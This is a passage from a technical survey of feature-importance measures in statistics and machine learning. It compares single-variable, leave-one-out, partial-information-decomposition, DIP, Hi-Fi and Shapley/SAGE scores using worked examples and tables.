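|---|---|---|---|
| follows | 1.188 | 0.573 | 0.032 |
| contradicts | 1.309 | 0.585 | −0.016 |
| neither | 1.064 | 0.553 | −0.016 |

The hypothesis alone gives about half of the usable information, even though judging whether it follows from the premise should require both sentences. This suggests that the people who wrote the hypotheses left clues to the label in their wording. The premise alone gives almost none of the usable information, but adding it to the hypothesis roughly doubles the amount.

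Ethayarajh and colleagues find 0.724 bits of usable information in the full text of a data set for detecting hate speech. Keeping only 50 potentially offensive words still leaves 0.490 bits. A model could therefore do well by matching a short list of words, and might miss subtler abuse.

They also find that those words add 0.482 bits once the model is given the text's sentiment (positive, negative or neutral). *Conditional probing* (2021) distinguishes this kind of measurement from subtracting one single-variable score from another. In the running example, subtracting X2's score from X1's gives zero, yet each feature adds 0.36 when the model already has the other.

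Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, turn these comparisons into ten pass-or-fail tests for data sets. One test checks whether an attribute alone provides more than 0.01 bits of information, and another checks whether it provides any that the rest of the input lacks. They apply the tests to pairs of Reddit replies, where a model must predict which reply readers preferred. The difference in length alone provides 0.066 bits, compared with 0.117 for the full text. Zhang and colleagues then train a language model using only pairs in which neither reply is more than twice as long as the other. Its average response falls from 108.8 words to 56.6, with almost no loss of accuracy in predicting preferences.

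Other researchers have applied usable information outside text classification. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026) uses the linear version to measure how much text improves forecasts based on a time series' past values, as the gain in R². *Observer-Usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric* (2025) judges an image by how much information a limited classifier can use from it for a given task. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the measure to the internal representations of learning systems, which can hold plenty of information about Y that simple models cannot extract. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) also starts from observers with limited computing power, but it measures the structure they can learn from a whole data set. This excludes whatever looks random to them, such as the output of a pseudorandom number generator.

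### What a score implies about dependence

Ewald and colleagues prove that, with the best possible predictors, a nonzero single-variable score implies that the feature and the target are dependent, under both squared error and cross-entropy. As with leave-one-out scores, dependence guarantees a nonzero score only under cross-entropy, because a feature that affects only the target's spread scores zero under squared error.

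The first implication still holds when the learner is too simple. Xu and colleagues prove that if X and Y are independent, usable information is zero for every predictive family. A restricted model class can therefore miss a real dependence, but it cannot produce a false one except through estimation error. Leave-one-out removal lacks this protection, as the earlier example of a linear model fitted to a curved relationship showed. However, a zero score from a restricted class is only weak evidence of independence, as Y = X² shows.

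This dependence is unconditional. The proxy X2 and Y are dependent, but they are independent once X1 is known. Since only two variables are involved, an analyst who just wants to know whether they are associated can also run a standard test of independence, which Ewald and colleagues consider particularly suitable here.

### Leave-one-group-in

The same procedure works for groups of features. Au and colleagues define the leave-one-group-in (LOGI) score as the loss of the null model minus the loss of a model trained only on the features in group G. Its population value is v(G), which includes any information the features provide only in combination.

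Au and colleagues suggest scoring each group of features on its own when a single feature is too little to work with and each additional group is expensive. A clinic may be able to afford only one set of measurements, or may want to know how well it can predict without brain imaging before paying for it. Social scientists could use the score to find which group of behaviours is most predictive by itself.

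Their simulation has 1,000 cases and three groups of ten features. The target is 2·U + V plus a little noise, where U and V are independent with variance 1. The features in group 1 are noisy versions of U, those in group 2 are near-copies of the ones in group 1, and those in group 3 are noisy versions of V. The learner is a support vector machine, and the scores are averages over ten splits of the data, with standard deviations in brackets:

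| Group | Alone (LOGI) | When removed (LOGO) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.93 (0.75) | −0.01 (0.02) |
| 2 | 3.93 (0.76) | 0.00 (0.02) |
| 3 | 0.58 (1.01) | 1.01 (0.22) |

The two rankings are in opposite order. Groups 1 and 2 each explain nearly all of the variance of 2·U, which is 4, so either makes the other unnecessary. Group 3 should score about 1 in both columns because nothing else predicts V. When a model has only group 3, the score is lower and varies far more, probably because the contribution of U acts as noise.

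If an analyst could keep only two groups and picked the top two from the LOGI column, those groups would explain about 4 of the 5 available units of variance. Groups 1 and 3 would instead explain nearly all 5. The later rounds of forward selection avoid this error by scoring each candidate alongside the groups already chosen.

The knock-in strategy in *Ranking Feature-Block Importance in Artificial Multiblock Neural Networks* looks similar but involves no retraining. It feeds one block of inputs through a trained network, holds the internal signals from all the other blocks at their averages, and measures how much information the resulting output shares with the network's normal output. A block can therefore score highly by reproducing the network's mistakes, whereas LOGI compares predictions with the target.

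### Screening, cheap measurements and stand-ins

To discard weak features before the main analysis, *TabSieve* (2026) ranks a table's columns by their mutual information with the target, then keeps the fewest top-ranked columns that account for 90% of the summed scores. It first deletes columns such as user IDs and email addresses. A column whose values are all different identifies each row and therefore its outcome, so it appears to contain all the information about the target. Scoring on a separate test set largely avoids this problem, because a model that has memorised old IDs cannot use them to predict outcomes for new ones.

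When variables share information, any rule based on summed scores counts that information more than once. If an analyst applied the 90% rule to the LOGI scores above, groups 1 and 2 would account for 7.86 of the total 8.44, or 93%. The rule would keep both copies and discard group 3, the only source of information about V. Screening by single-variable scores is safest when the cut-off is low and a later step deals with duplicates.

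The single-variable score is a more direct guide when the analyst can use only one feature. In the running example, a clinic that could afford only one of the two tests would get 90% of the pair's value from either. The leave-one-out score of 0.36 would badly understate the value of the first test, though it correctly measures the value of buying the second.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen also recommend the score for finding variables that can stand in for others when the full set is unavailable. A good stand-in has a high single-variable score, but its leave-one-out score may well be close to zero, as with the proxy that scores 0.81 on the first and 0 on the second. If measuring X1 required a biopsy and X2 only a blood sample, losing 0.19 in explained variance might be acceptable.

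### Detecting leakage of the target

Leakage occurs when a feature contains information about the outcome that nobody would have at the time of prediction. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will develop an infection, and its table includes the name and dose of an antibiotic that doctors prescribe only after diagnosing one. Either column is nearly enough to identify the infected patients. Leave-one-out scores could hide the problem, because removing one column leaves the other in the data. In best-first scoring, a model trained on either column alone would score close to the maximum, so both columns would rank at the top.

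A suspiciously high score is a reason to investigate the column, but some legitimate measurements are that predictive. The score also cannot reveal a leak that affects only a few cases, because the leak's average effect would be small. To confirm or rule out a leak, the analyst has to find out when and how each value was recorded.

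## Unique, shared and joint information

A feature's leave-one-out score can include more than its unique information, although the two are commonly equated. In the running example, when the correlation between the features is −0.8, each feature scores 0.36 on removal but only 0.04 alone. The single-variable score measures total information, which unique information cannot exceed, so the 0.36 cannot all be unique information.

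Features can also carry joint information, which a model can use only when it has several of them together. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) introduced partial information decomposition, a framework for separating joint information from unique and shared information.

### Three equations for four parts

Suppose that a model predicts Y from two features. Williams and Beer split the information that the pair carries about Y into four parts:

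- information unique to X1, which X2 does not supply
- information unique to X2, which X1 does not supply
- shared information, which either feature supplies by itself
- joint information, which neither feature supplies by itself but the two supply together

A model with X1 alone can use the part unique to X1 and the shared part. A model with both features can use all four. This gives three equations:

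single-variable score of X1 = unique to X1 + shared,

single-variable score of X2 = unique to X2 + shared,

value of the pair = unique to X1 + unique to X2 + shared + joint.

The leave-one-out score of X1 is the value of the pair minus the single-variable score of X2, so

leave-one-out score of X1 = unique to X1 + joint.

The gap between the two scores of X1 is therefore

single-variable score − leave-one-out score = shared − joint.

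So single-variable scoring measures total information in the sense used earlier, but leave-one-out removal measures unique information only when there is no joint information.

If none of the parts can be negative, a feature that scores higher on removal than alone must have joint information with the other. But a feature can also have joint information without scoring higher on removal. In an example from Williams and Beer, the target has three equally likely outcomes, such as three faults in an engine. One test is positive only for fault A and another only for fault B. Each test scores 0.92 bits alone and 0.67 bits on removal, so there is more shared than joint information. There is still some joint information, because two negative results identify fault C, which neither test can do alone. By Williams and Beer's measure, joint information makes up half of each leave-one-out score.

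Information theorists had long used the gap between the two scores, calling it interaction information and sometimes reversing its sign. Williams and Beer objected that it confounds shared with joint information. A gap of zero could mean that the features have neither, or equal amounts of both.

### Four cases

In each of these cases the two features play symmetrical roles, so one set of scores describes both:

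| Case | Unit | Alone | On removal | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated bit | bits | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Independent additive features | explained variance | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Exclusive-or | bits | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Running example with r = −0.8 | explained variance | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

In the duplicated-bit example, Y is a fair coin flip and both features record the result, so all of the information about Y is shared. The common summary is correct in this case, since neither feature has unique information and either one is enough to predict Y.

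The independent additive features are the running example with r = 0. Each feature explains one unit of variance, whether or not the model already has the other, so the two scores agree in variance but not in bits. With a noise variance of 1, each feature carries 0.29 bits alone and 0.50 on removal. Barrett (2014), in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*, traces this difference to the logarithm in the definition of information. Learning X1 first cuts the variance of Y from 3 to 2, a reduction of one third. Learning it after X2 cuts the variance from 2 to 1, a reduction of one half, so the same unit of variance provides more bits. Whether such features have joint information therefore depends on the loss.

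In the exclusive-or case, X1 and X2 are independent fair bits, and Y is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Knowing X1 alone leaves Y equally likely to be 0 or 1, but knowing both features determines Y. A best-first ranking would put both features at the bottom, although removing either one reduces prediction to chance. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, compare joint information to an encrypted letter and a second letter that explains how to decrypt it. Ewald and colleagues use exclusive-or to show that a feature can be associated with the target given the other features, even if it has no association with the target on its own.

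Joint information does not require an interaction in the equation for Y. In the running example with r = −0.8, Y is just the sum of the features plus noise. When X1 is 1, the expected value of X2 is −0.8, so the expected sum is only 0.2, and X1 alone hardly changes the prediction. X1 becomes much more useful when the model also has X2, because the prediction can then use X2's actual value instead of its expected value given X1.

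*Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) gives a more familiar version. Doing the homework adds four points to a student's exam result, and attending a review session adds two. Half of the students do the homework and half attend the session, but only a quarter of those who do the homework attend. Students who attend have the same average result as those who don't, because they are less likely to have done the homework, which exactly offsets the session's benefit. Attendance therefore scores 0 alone and 0.75 on removal. Regression analysts call this suppression or enhancement.

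A recording of pure noise can be useful for the same reason. Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral (2021), in *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection*, simulate a feature X1 that measures a signal with some added noise, and include that noise as a separate feature. The noise is unrelated to the target, but a model that has both features can subtract the noise from X1 and recover the signal. Their selection procedure chose X1 first and then the noise. It rejected another measurement of the signal, which was clearly informative alone but added no information beyond X1.

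### Why "unique" depends on a definition

The decomposition has four unknown parts but only three equations, so the two single-variable scores and the value of the pair don't determine how much information is unique, even when all three are known exactly. Fixing one part determines the other three, and researchers usually start by defining shared information.

Williams and Beer define redundancy by taking, for each possible outcome of the target, the smaller of the amounts of information that the two features provide about it, then averaging over all outcomes. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that this does not fully capture redundancy. Liardi and colleagues describe the standard counterexample, in which the target consists of two independent bits and each feature equals a different one. Both features provide one bit about every outcome, so by this definition they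 share one bit, even though they are independent.

Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to the problem and find no consensus. Some of the proposed requirements are incompatible. One of them, the identity axiom, requires that when the target is a copy of two features, their shared information equals the mutual information between them. This correctly gives zero in the counterexample. But *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that, with three or more features, no decomposition can satisfy this axiom together with Williams and Beer's axioms and the rule that no part is negative.

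With three features, the identity axiom can force part of the decomposition to be negative. Suppose two features are independent bits, the third is their exclusive-or, and the target is a copy of all three. Any two of the features are independent, so under the identity axiom they share no information about the target. Each feature's bit is also available from the other two together. This gives three separate parts of one bit each, but the target contains only two bits of information, so some other part has to be negative.

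### Two answers for the running example

With r = 0.8 and a noise variance of 1, each feature in the running example scores about 0.88 bits alone and 0.22 bits on removal. The common summary would imply that 0.22 bits are unique to each.

Barrett studies normally distributed variables and defines shared information as the smaller of the two single-variable scores. Under this minimum-information definition, the weaker feature has no unique information. The features in the running example are equally strong, so neither has any. All 0.88 bits of each feature's single-variable score are shared, and all 0.22 bits of the leave-one-out score are joint.

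This is less arbitrary than it looks. Barrett proves that for normal variables with a single target, the same answer follows from any decomposition without negative parts in which unique and shared information depend only on each feature's separate relationship with Y. Wollstadt and colleagues describe one of these, by Bertschinger and colleagues. It considers every joint distribution q that preserves both the relationship between X1 and Y and the relationship between X2 and Y, and sets

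unique to X1 = the smallest value of I(Y; X1 | X2) under any such q.

In the running example, X1 and X2 have the same relationship with Y, so X2 is an exact copy of X1 in one of the permitted distributions. Removing X1 would then lose no information about Y, which means its unique information is zero.

The argument for ignoring how the features relate to each other comes from decision-making. If one person sees only X1, another sees only X2, and the two features are equally reliable for predicting Y, neither person can make better decisions than the other, so on this view neither feature has unique information about Y.

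Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, examine a rival definition that assumes as little shared and joint information as the scores allow:

unique to X1 = the smaller of X1's single-variable and leave-one-out scores.

They call the smaller of the shared and joint parts the overlap, and here the overlap is zero. For the running example, the two definitions give opposite accounts of the leave-one-out score:

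| Definition | Unique to each feature | Shared | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| minimum-information | 0 | 0.88 bits | 0.22 bits |
| zero-overlap | 0.22 bits | 0.66 bits | 0 |

In both rows the parts add up to the pair's 1.10 bits.

Van Santen and colleagues also consider the earlier case of a coin flip and a sensor that is right nine times in ten. A second display wired to the same sensor adds no information, but a second sensor with independent errors adds 0.21 bits, because agreement between the two sensors is strong evidence. Under the zero-overlap definition, those bits are unique to the second sensor. Under Bertschinger and colleagues' definition they are joint, because each sensor, taken separately, has the same relationship with the coin as each display did. Both descriptions seem reasonable, since the second sensor brings new evidence but, used alone, is no more informative about the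 coin than the first.

Each definition also has an awkward case. Barrett shows that minimum-information sharing does not depend on the correlation between the features, as long as each feature's correlation with the target stays the same. Under this definition, even the independent additive features count as sharing all 0.29 bits that each carries alone.

The zero-overlap definition fails on a different example. Let A, B and C be independent fair bits. X1 consists of A and B, X2 of A and C, and Y of A together with the exclusive-or of B and C. Intuitively, the features share A, jointly supply the exclusive-or, and have no unique information about Y. But each feature scores one bit alone and one bit on removal, so the zero-overlap definition counts one bit as unique to each and none as shared. Van Santen and colleagues agree that an overlap of one bit is the natural choice when, as here, there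 is one shared bit and one separate joint bit.

These scores match those of the two features that each contain a different half of the target. In both cases, each feature scores one bit alone and one bit on removal, and the pair scores two bits. But intuitively all of the information is unique in that case and none of it is here, so no formula that uses only the scores can get both right. Bertschinger and colleagues' definition does, because it uses the full relationship between each feature and the target, but it reduces to the minimum-information rule for normal variables such as those in the running example.

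### What the scores establish under any definition

Some conclusions hold regardless of the dispute. Van Santen and colleagues prove that, in every two-feature decomposition with no negative parts, a feature's unique information is at most the smaller of its two scores. A leave-one-out score is therefore an upper limit on unique information. In the running example with r = 0.8, the unique part is between 0 and 0.22 bits, and the shared part is between 0.66 and 0.88 bits.

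The range can be much narrower. With r = −0.8, each feature carries 0.02 bits alone and removing either one loses 0.22 bits, so at least 0.20 bits must be joint. For the duplicated bit, and likewise for exclusive-or, every decomposition without negative parts gives the same values. If one feature scores higher alone than the other, its unique information is at least the difference between the two scores.

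Wollstadt and colleagues avoid the dispute by not separating unique from joint information at all. They define the relevancy of a candidate feature F, given a set of features already selected, as

relevancy of F = unique to F + joint with the selected features = I(Y; F | selected features).

A feature's relevancy is the sum of its unique and joint information. This sum is a conditional mutual information, so its value does not depend on how one divides it. If the selected set contains every other feature, relevancy is the leave-one-out score under cross-entropy. Relevancy suits feature selection by conditional mutual information because an analyst deciding whether to add a feature gains from both its unique and its joint information, but not from information that the selected features already supply.

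The same definition extends the equations to any number of features if we treat all the other features as a single source. Shared information then includes anything the other features can supply together, even if none can supply it alone. A full decomposition would list every such combination separately, but it soon becomes impractical because the number of parts grows from 4 for two features to 18 for three and 166 for four.

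### DIP: separating interactions from dependencies

König and colleagues examine why the two scores differ. Their method, DIP ("disentangling interactions and dependencies"), divides a feature's leave-one-out score under squared error to separate the effects of its interactions with the other features from the effects of its dependencies on them. An interaction is an effect on the target that no sum of separate effects can reproduce, as in exclusive-or. A dependency is a statistical relationship between the features.

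To apply DIP to feature j, the analyst compares two models. The full model f can combine the features in any way. The restricted model g has to be a sum of two functions,

g = gⱼ(feature j) + g₀(all other features).

The other features may interact with one another inside g₀, but not with j. Whatever the best full model can predict that the best restricted model cannot is the pure interaction, h = f − g. König and colleagues prove that

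leave-one-out score of j = single-variable score of j + Var(h) − D,

where

D = Var(E[gⱼ | other features]) + Var(E[g₀ | feature j]) + 2·Cov(gⱼ, g₀).

Var(h) is the contribution of interactions and is never negative. D is the effect of dependencies. Its first two terms measure how well each side can predict the other's contribution, so they always lower the leave-one-out score. The covariance term can have either sign. It is negative when values that tend to occur together push the target in opposite directions, as homework and the review session do.

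In the running example, the restricted model is already perfect, with gⱼ = X1 and g₀ = X2, so h is zero and D = 2r² + 2r. With r = 0.8, D is 2.88, the difference between a score of 3.24 alone and 0.36 on removal. With r = −0.8, D is −0.32, because the score is only 0.04 alone but still 0.36 on removal.

D depends on more than the correlation between features. König and colleagues construct two strongly correlated features, each a two-digit number, with the same first digit but independent last digits. The target is the sum of the last digits. Since the shared first digit carries no information about the target, D is zero, and each feature gets the same score when used alone as when removed.

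An analyst who has already computed both scores needs to fit only one more model per feature, the restricted one. The difference in test error between the restricted and full models estimates Var(h), and D follows by subtraction.

The extra model is necessary because interactions and dependencies can cancel. König and colleagues' example is

Y = X1 + X2 + √6·X1·X2,

where X1 and X2 are standard normal with a correlation of 0.5. Each feature explains exactly half of the variance alone and half on removal, just like two independent features without the product term. In fact, interactions add 2.70 to each leave-one-out score and dependencies subtract 2.70. Even the predictive value of every possible set of features would not reveal this.

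König and colleagues apply DIP to 6,496 wines, predicting each wine's quality rating from ten chemical measurements. Density and residual sugar have the highest leave-one-out scores, and citric acid scores close to zero. The decomposition shows that residual sugar predicts little by itself and that its score comes mostly from dependencies. Citric acid is one of the best single predictors, but other features, especially volatile acidity, can replace it.

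Sugar shows the same offsetting effects as the running example with r = −0.8. Sugar makes wine denser, and the two have a correlation of 0.55. Denser wines tend to get lower ratings, with a correlation of −0.30, while sugar's correlation with the rating is only −0.03. When König and colleagues divide the wines into six groups by density, the average correlation between sugar and rating within the groups is 0.17. Sweeter wines therefore tend to get somewhat higher ratings than other wines of similar density.

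Interactions matter more in their analysis of California house prices. Longitude and latitude have the highest leave-one-out scores, mostly because a model needs both to locate a district. A ranking by single-variable scores would greatly understate the value of location.

### Hi-Fi: searching for the least and most favourable company

Hi-Fi, the method in *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition*, looks at a feature's gain over many different sets of other features. Let L(z) be the drop in squared error when feature j joins the set z. With the empty set, L is the single-variable score. With all the other features, it is the leave-one-out score. Hi-Fi searches for the sets that make L smallest and largest, and defines

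unique = smallest L(z),

redundant = L(empty set) − smallest L(z),

synergistic = largest L(z) − L(empty set).

The three parts sum to the largest L(z), so with three or more features, the quantity Hi-Fi divides may be larger than the usual leave-one-out score. For two features, its formulas match the zero-overlap definition, except that they use explained variance instead of bits.

Testing every set takes a lot of computation, since a feature with 20 companions has more than a million possible sets. Hi-Fi therefore uses a greedy search. To find the largest gain, it repeatedly adds the companion that raises L the most, given those already chosen. Before accepting a companion, it compares the change in L with the changes that shuffled copies of that companion produce, and it stops when chance could explain the difference. The search for the smallest gain works the same way.

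A greedy search can stop too early. Suppose Y is 1 when an odd number of three independent fair bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. No pair of the bits helps predict Y, so the search would stop at the first step and report no synergy, even though the three bits together determine Y. On the real and simulated data sets in the Hi-Fi study, an exhaustive search gave the same results as the greedy one.

The largest of these data sets has about 4.75 million simulated protons and pions, two kinds of subatomic particle, which a model must tell apart using six detector signals. Velocity has the largest unique part. Momentum has a small unique part but strong synergy with velocity, and the scattering angle is redundant with both. The physics supports this result, because momentum and velocity together determine a particle's mass, and protons are heavier than pions.

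### How the two methods differ

DIP separates interactions from dependencies, while Hi-Fi separates redundancy from synergy, regardless of cause. The cases below show the difference. All values are explained variance, so the maximum in the first two rows, which use bits coded as 0 and 1, is 0.25. A negative value in the DIP columns lowers the leave-one-out score.

| Case | Alone | On removal | DIP: interactions | DIP: dependencies | Hi-Fi: unique | Hi-Fi: redundant | Hi-Fi: synergistic |
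|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated bit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Running example, r = 0.8 | 3.24 | 0.36 | 0 | −2.88 | 0.36 | 2.88 | 0 |
| Running example, r = −0.8 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.32 |
| König and colleagues' cancelling example | 5.25 | 5.25 | 2.70 | −2.70 | 5.25 | 0 | 0 |

Hi-Fi shows synergy in both exclusive-or and the running example with r = −0.8. DIP attributes the exclusive-or result to an interaction and the running example's result to a dependency. In the cancelling example, Hi-Fi shows only unique predictive value because the two opposing effects don't appear in either score.

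This matters when an analyst wants to explain a synergy. In *Cooperative effects in feature importance of individual patterns*, Ontivero-Ortega, Fania and colleagues (2025) extend Hi-Fi to individual cases and use it to study deaths from Alzheimer's disease in 107 Italian provinces. They predict mortality from 32 features and find that the most synergistic are ozone, nitrogen dioxide and PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across). Urban green space has a correlation of only −0.07 with mortality but shows synergy with several pollutants, and they suggest that greenery may modify the pollutants' effects. However, their model is a linear regression, which cannot represent one feature modifying the effect of another, so the synergy must come from correlations between the features, as in the running example with r = −0.8. Testing their suggestion would need a model that allows interactions,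 and DIP could then show how much those interactions contribute.

Hi-Fi has the advantage when a feature's usefulness depends on which other features are present. It also identifies those features, whereas DIP can find them only by examining features in pairs. Suppose an exact copy of X1 is added to the exclusive-or data. X1 scores zero alone because it is useful only with X2, and zero on removal because the copy replaces it. DIP compares X1 only with all the other features together, so its interaction and dependency terms for X1 are zero as well. Hi-Fi also measures the gain from adding X1 to X2 alone, which is 0.25, the full variance of Y. X1's Shapley value is also positive, because it averages over such intermediate sets.

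## Scores that average over many sets of features

Suppose an analyst builds a model by adding features one at a time and records how much the predictive value v rises at each step. The first feature added gets its single-variable score, and the last gets its leave-one-out score. A feature added in between gets an amount that depends on which features are already in the model. In the running example with r = 0.8, whichever feature is added first gets 3.24 and the other gets 0.36. The total is 3.60 in either order, but the data don't determine which feature should go first.

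Sometimes the circumstances determine the order in which to score features. For example, a clinic that asks about symptoms before ordering a scan could score the symptoms first and then the scan. Without such a reason to choose one order, an analyst can score the features in every order and average each feature's scores.

### Averaging over orders in regression

In a 1980 textbook, Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed this average for linear regression. For each order of the variables, they recorded how much R² rose when a variable entered, then averaged the increases over all orders. The relaimpo software calls the average "lmg" after their initials, and its "first" and "last" measures are the two ends of the range. The method was adopted slowly, partly because of the computation. Ten variables have 3,628,800 orders, but R² depends only on which variables are in the model, so the analyst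 needs just 1,024 regressions, one for each set.

The psychologist David Budescu proposed a more cautious method, dominance analysis, in 1993. One variable dominates another if it adds more to R² than the other does, no matter which of the remaining variables are already in the model. For some pairs, neither variable dominates. In the earlier simulation by Au and colleagues, groups 1 and 2 are near-copies that each explain about 4 units of variance, and group 3 explains a separate unit. Group 1 adds more than group 3 to an empty model (4 against 1) but less to a model that already has group 2 (0 against 1), so neither dominates the other.

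For such pairs, dominance analysis compares averages instead, and these equal the averages of Lindeman, Merenda and Gold. Groups 1 and 2 get 2 units each and group 3 gets 1. An analyst who kept the two highest-scoring groups would therefore keep both copies and lose group 3, the same mistake as with single-variable scores.

*High-dimensional regression and variable selection using CAR scores* (2010) lists three properties that analysts want from an importance measure. The scores should add up to the total R², none should be negative, and if the variables form blocks uncorrelated with each other, the scores within a block should add up to what that block explains. In the running example, the "first" scores add up to 6.48 and the "last" scores to 0.72, so neither adds up to the total of 3.60. The average over orders has all three properties in linear regression, but so do other measures, which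 is one reason the choice remains open. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, observes that researchers often want to know which variables matter most, but that most regression models are not specifically suited to answering this.

### The Shapley value

The same average appeared earlier in game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how players who earn something together should divide it when each player's contribution depends on who else is playing. In feature importance, the players are the features and the earnings are v. For p features,

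Shapley value of j = average over all p! orders of [v(features before j, with j) − v(features before j)].

Equivalently, the Shapley value averages j's gain over all sets of each size, then averages those results over the p sizes from 0 to p − 1. Size 0 gives the single-variable score, and size p − 1 gives the leave-one-out score. With two features, the Shapley value is the mean of these two scores. With ten features, each of the two scores gets a tenth of the weight, and sets of sizes 1 to 8 get the other 80%.

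| Case | Alone | On removal | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, r = 0.8, either feature | 3.24 | 0.36 | 1.80 |
| Running example, r = −0.8, either feature | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Y = X1 + noise, r = 0.9: X1 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.595 |
| Y = X1 + noise, r = 0.9: X2 (proxy) | 0.81 | 0 | 0.405 |

In the earlier exclusive-or data with an extra copy of X1, X1 scores zero both on its own and when removed from the full set. It adds 0.25 in only one of the six possible orders of adding the features, so its Shapley value is about 0.04.

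Shapley proved that only this division satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v for the full set of features.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set scores zero.
- Linearity: if an analyst adds two value functions together, such as the explained variances of two targets, each feature's score is the sum of its two separate scores.

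### SAGE

Exact Shapley values require v for every set of features, and therefore a separate model for each set. Covert and colleagues avoid this with SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), which uses one trained model f. When only the features in S are available, SAGE replaces the model's output with the restricted prediction

f_S = E[f(all features) | features in S].

For a set S of available features, f_S is the model's average prediction over the values that the missing features could take, given the available ones. The value of S is the drop in risk when f_S replaces the model's overall mean prediction.

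In the running example, the best model predicts X1 + X2. If only X1 is available, the average of X2 given X1 is 0.8·X1, so the restricted prediction is 1.8·X1, the same as retraining on X1 would give. Covert and colleagues prove that when f is the best possible predictor, each restricted prediction is the best possible for its feature set, under both squared error and cross-entropy. SAGE values then equal the population Shapley values.

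With a worse model they can differ. For example, a model that predicts 1.8·X1 never uses X2. When only X2 is available, the restricted prediction is 1.44·X2, which still predicts Y well. SAGE gives 1.68 to X1 and 1.56 to X2, although changing X2 would never change the model's output. Covert and colleagues note that features the model doesn't use can score above zero, and suggest that this is sometimes desirable.

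They estimate the scores by sampling:

1. Choose a random case and a random order of the features.
2. Start from the mean prediction and measure its loss.
3. Reveal the case's features one at a time. After each one, draw values for the features that are still missing, average the model's predictions over the draws, and measure the loss.
4. Credit each feature with the drop in loss when it is revealed.
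5. Repeat with other cases and orders, and average each feature's credits.

Averaging SHAP explanations of each prediction's loss would give the same values, but this needed 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations in the paper's tests.

Step 3 should draw the missing values from their distribution given the revealed ones, but that distribution is hard to estimate, so in practice Covert and colleagues draw them from the overall distribution of the data. For the model that predicts 1.8·X1, this gives X1 the full 3.24 and X2 zero. They acknowledge that the shortcut makes the scores reflect the model's mechanism more and the information in the features less.

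With cross-entropy and the best predictor, revealing feature j after a set of features S adds the conditional mutual information I(Y; j | S). The SAGE value of feature j is therefore the average of this quantity over all sets S of the other features, with equal weight for each set size. In the running example with a noise variance of 1, each feature's value is the mean of 0.88 and 0.22 bits, or 0.55 bits. Each average can combine unique, shared and joint information in proportions that cannot be determined from the score.

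Shapley values are also the best additive approximation to v, in a weighted least-squares sense. Adding the scores of the features in S should therefore give a rough idea of v(S). Covert and colleagues tested this by retraining models on several thousand sets of features per data set, then correlating each model's performance with the sum of its features' scores:

| Data set | Single-variable | Leave-one-out | SAGE |
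|---|---|---|---|
| bank marketing | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| bike rentals | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| credit quality | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| breast cancer genes | 0.87 | −0.04 | 0.86 |
| handwritten digits | 0.49 | −0.45 | 0.49 |

Leave-one-out scores fail on the digit images because a model retrained without any one pixel performs almost as well. SAGE does well on every data set, but single-variable scores are nearly as good on most of them and slightly better on the cancer genes. For this purpose, much of the benefit came from not using leave-one-out scores, and averaging over orders added little to single-variable scoring.

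### A proxy for half of an interaction

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen give an example in which the three kinds of score disagree completely. Let Z, W and U be independent standard normal variables, and let

Y = Z·W + noise,

Q = r·Z + √(1 − r²)·U.

The analyst observes Z, W and Q but not U, so Q is an imperfect copy of Z. Under squared error, the single-variable scores are all 0 because no feature improves the prediction on its own. Knowing Z, for instance, leaves the sign of Z·W undetermined, so the best prediction is still zero.

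Together, Z and W explain all of the predictable variance, which is 1. Without Z, the best prediction is r·Q·W, which has variance r². The leave-one-out scores are therefore 1 − r² for Z and 1 for W. Q scores 0 because it is useful only as a substitute for Z.

With r = 0.6, the six orders divide the variance as follows:

| Order | Gain from Z | Gain from W | Gain from Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z, W, Q | 0 | 1 | 0 |
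| Z, Q, W | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| W, Z, Q | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| W, Q, Z | 0.64 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Q, Z, W | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Q, W, Z | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.06 |

In general, the Shapley values are 1/2 − r²/3 for Z, 1/2 + r²/6 for W and r²/6 for Q. The proxy, Q, contributes only when the features are added in the order W, Q, Z.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen say this credit is not an error. Q helps predict Y when W is available and Z is not, and a score that averages over all sets should count that help. It would matter to a hospital that always has Q but sometimes lacks the result of test Z.

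For an analyst choosing which columns to keep, however, the credit is misleading. A model that already has Z and W gains nothing from Q, yet Q's score of 0.06 looks like a small contribution. Without Q, Z and W would score 0.50 each. Adding Q raises W's score to 0.56, even though neither W nor its relationship with Y has changed. The 0.06 is correct under Shapley's definition of credit, but whether that definition measures importance is disputed.

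### Do Shapley values solve the problem of correlation?

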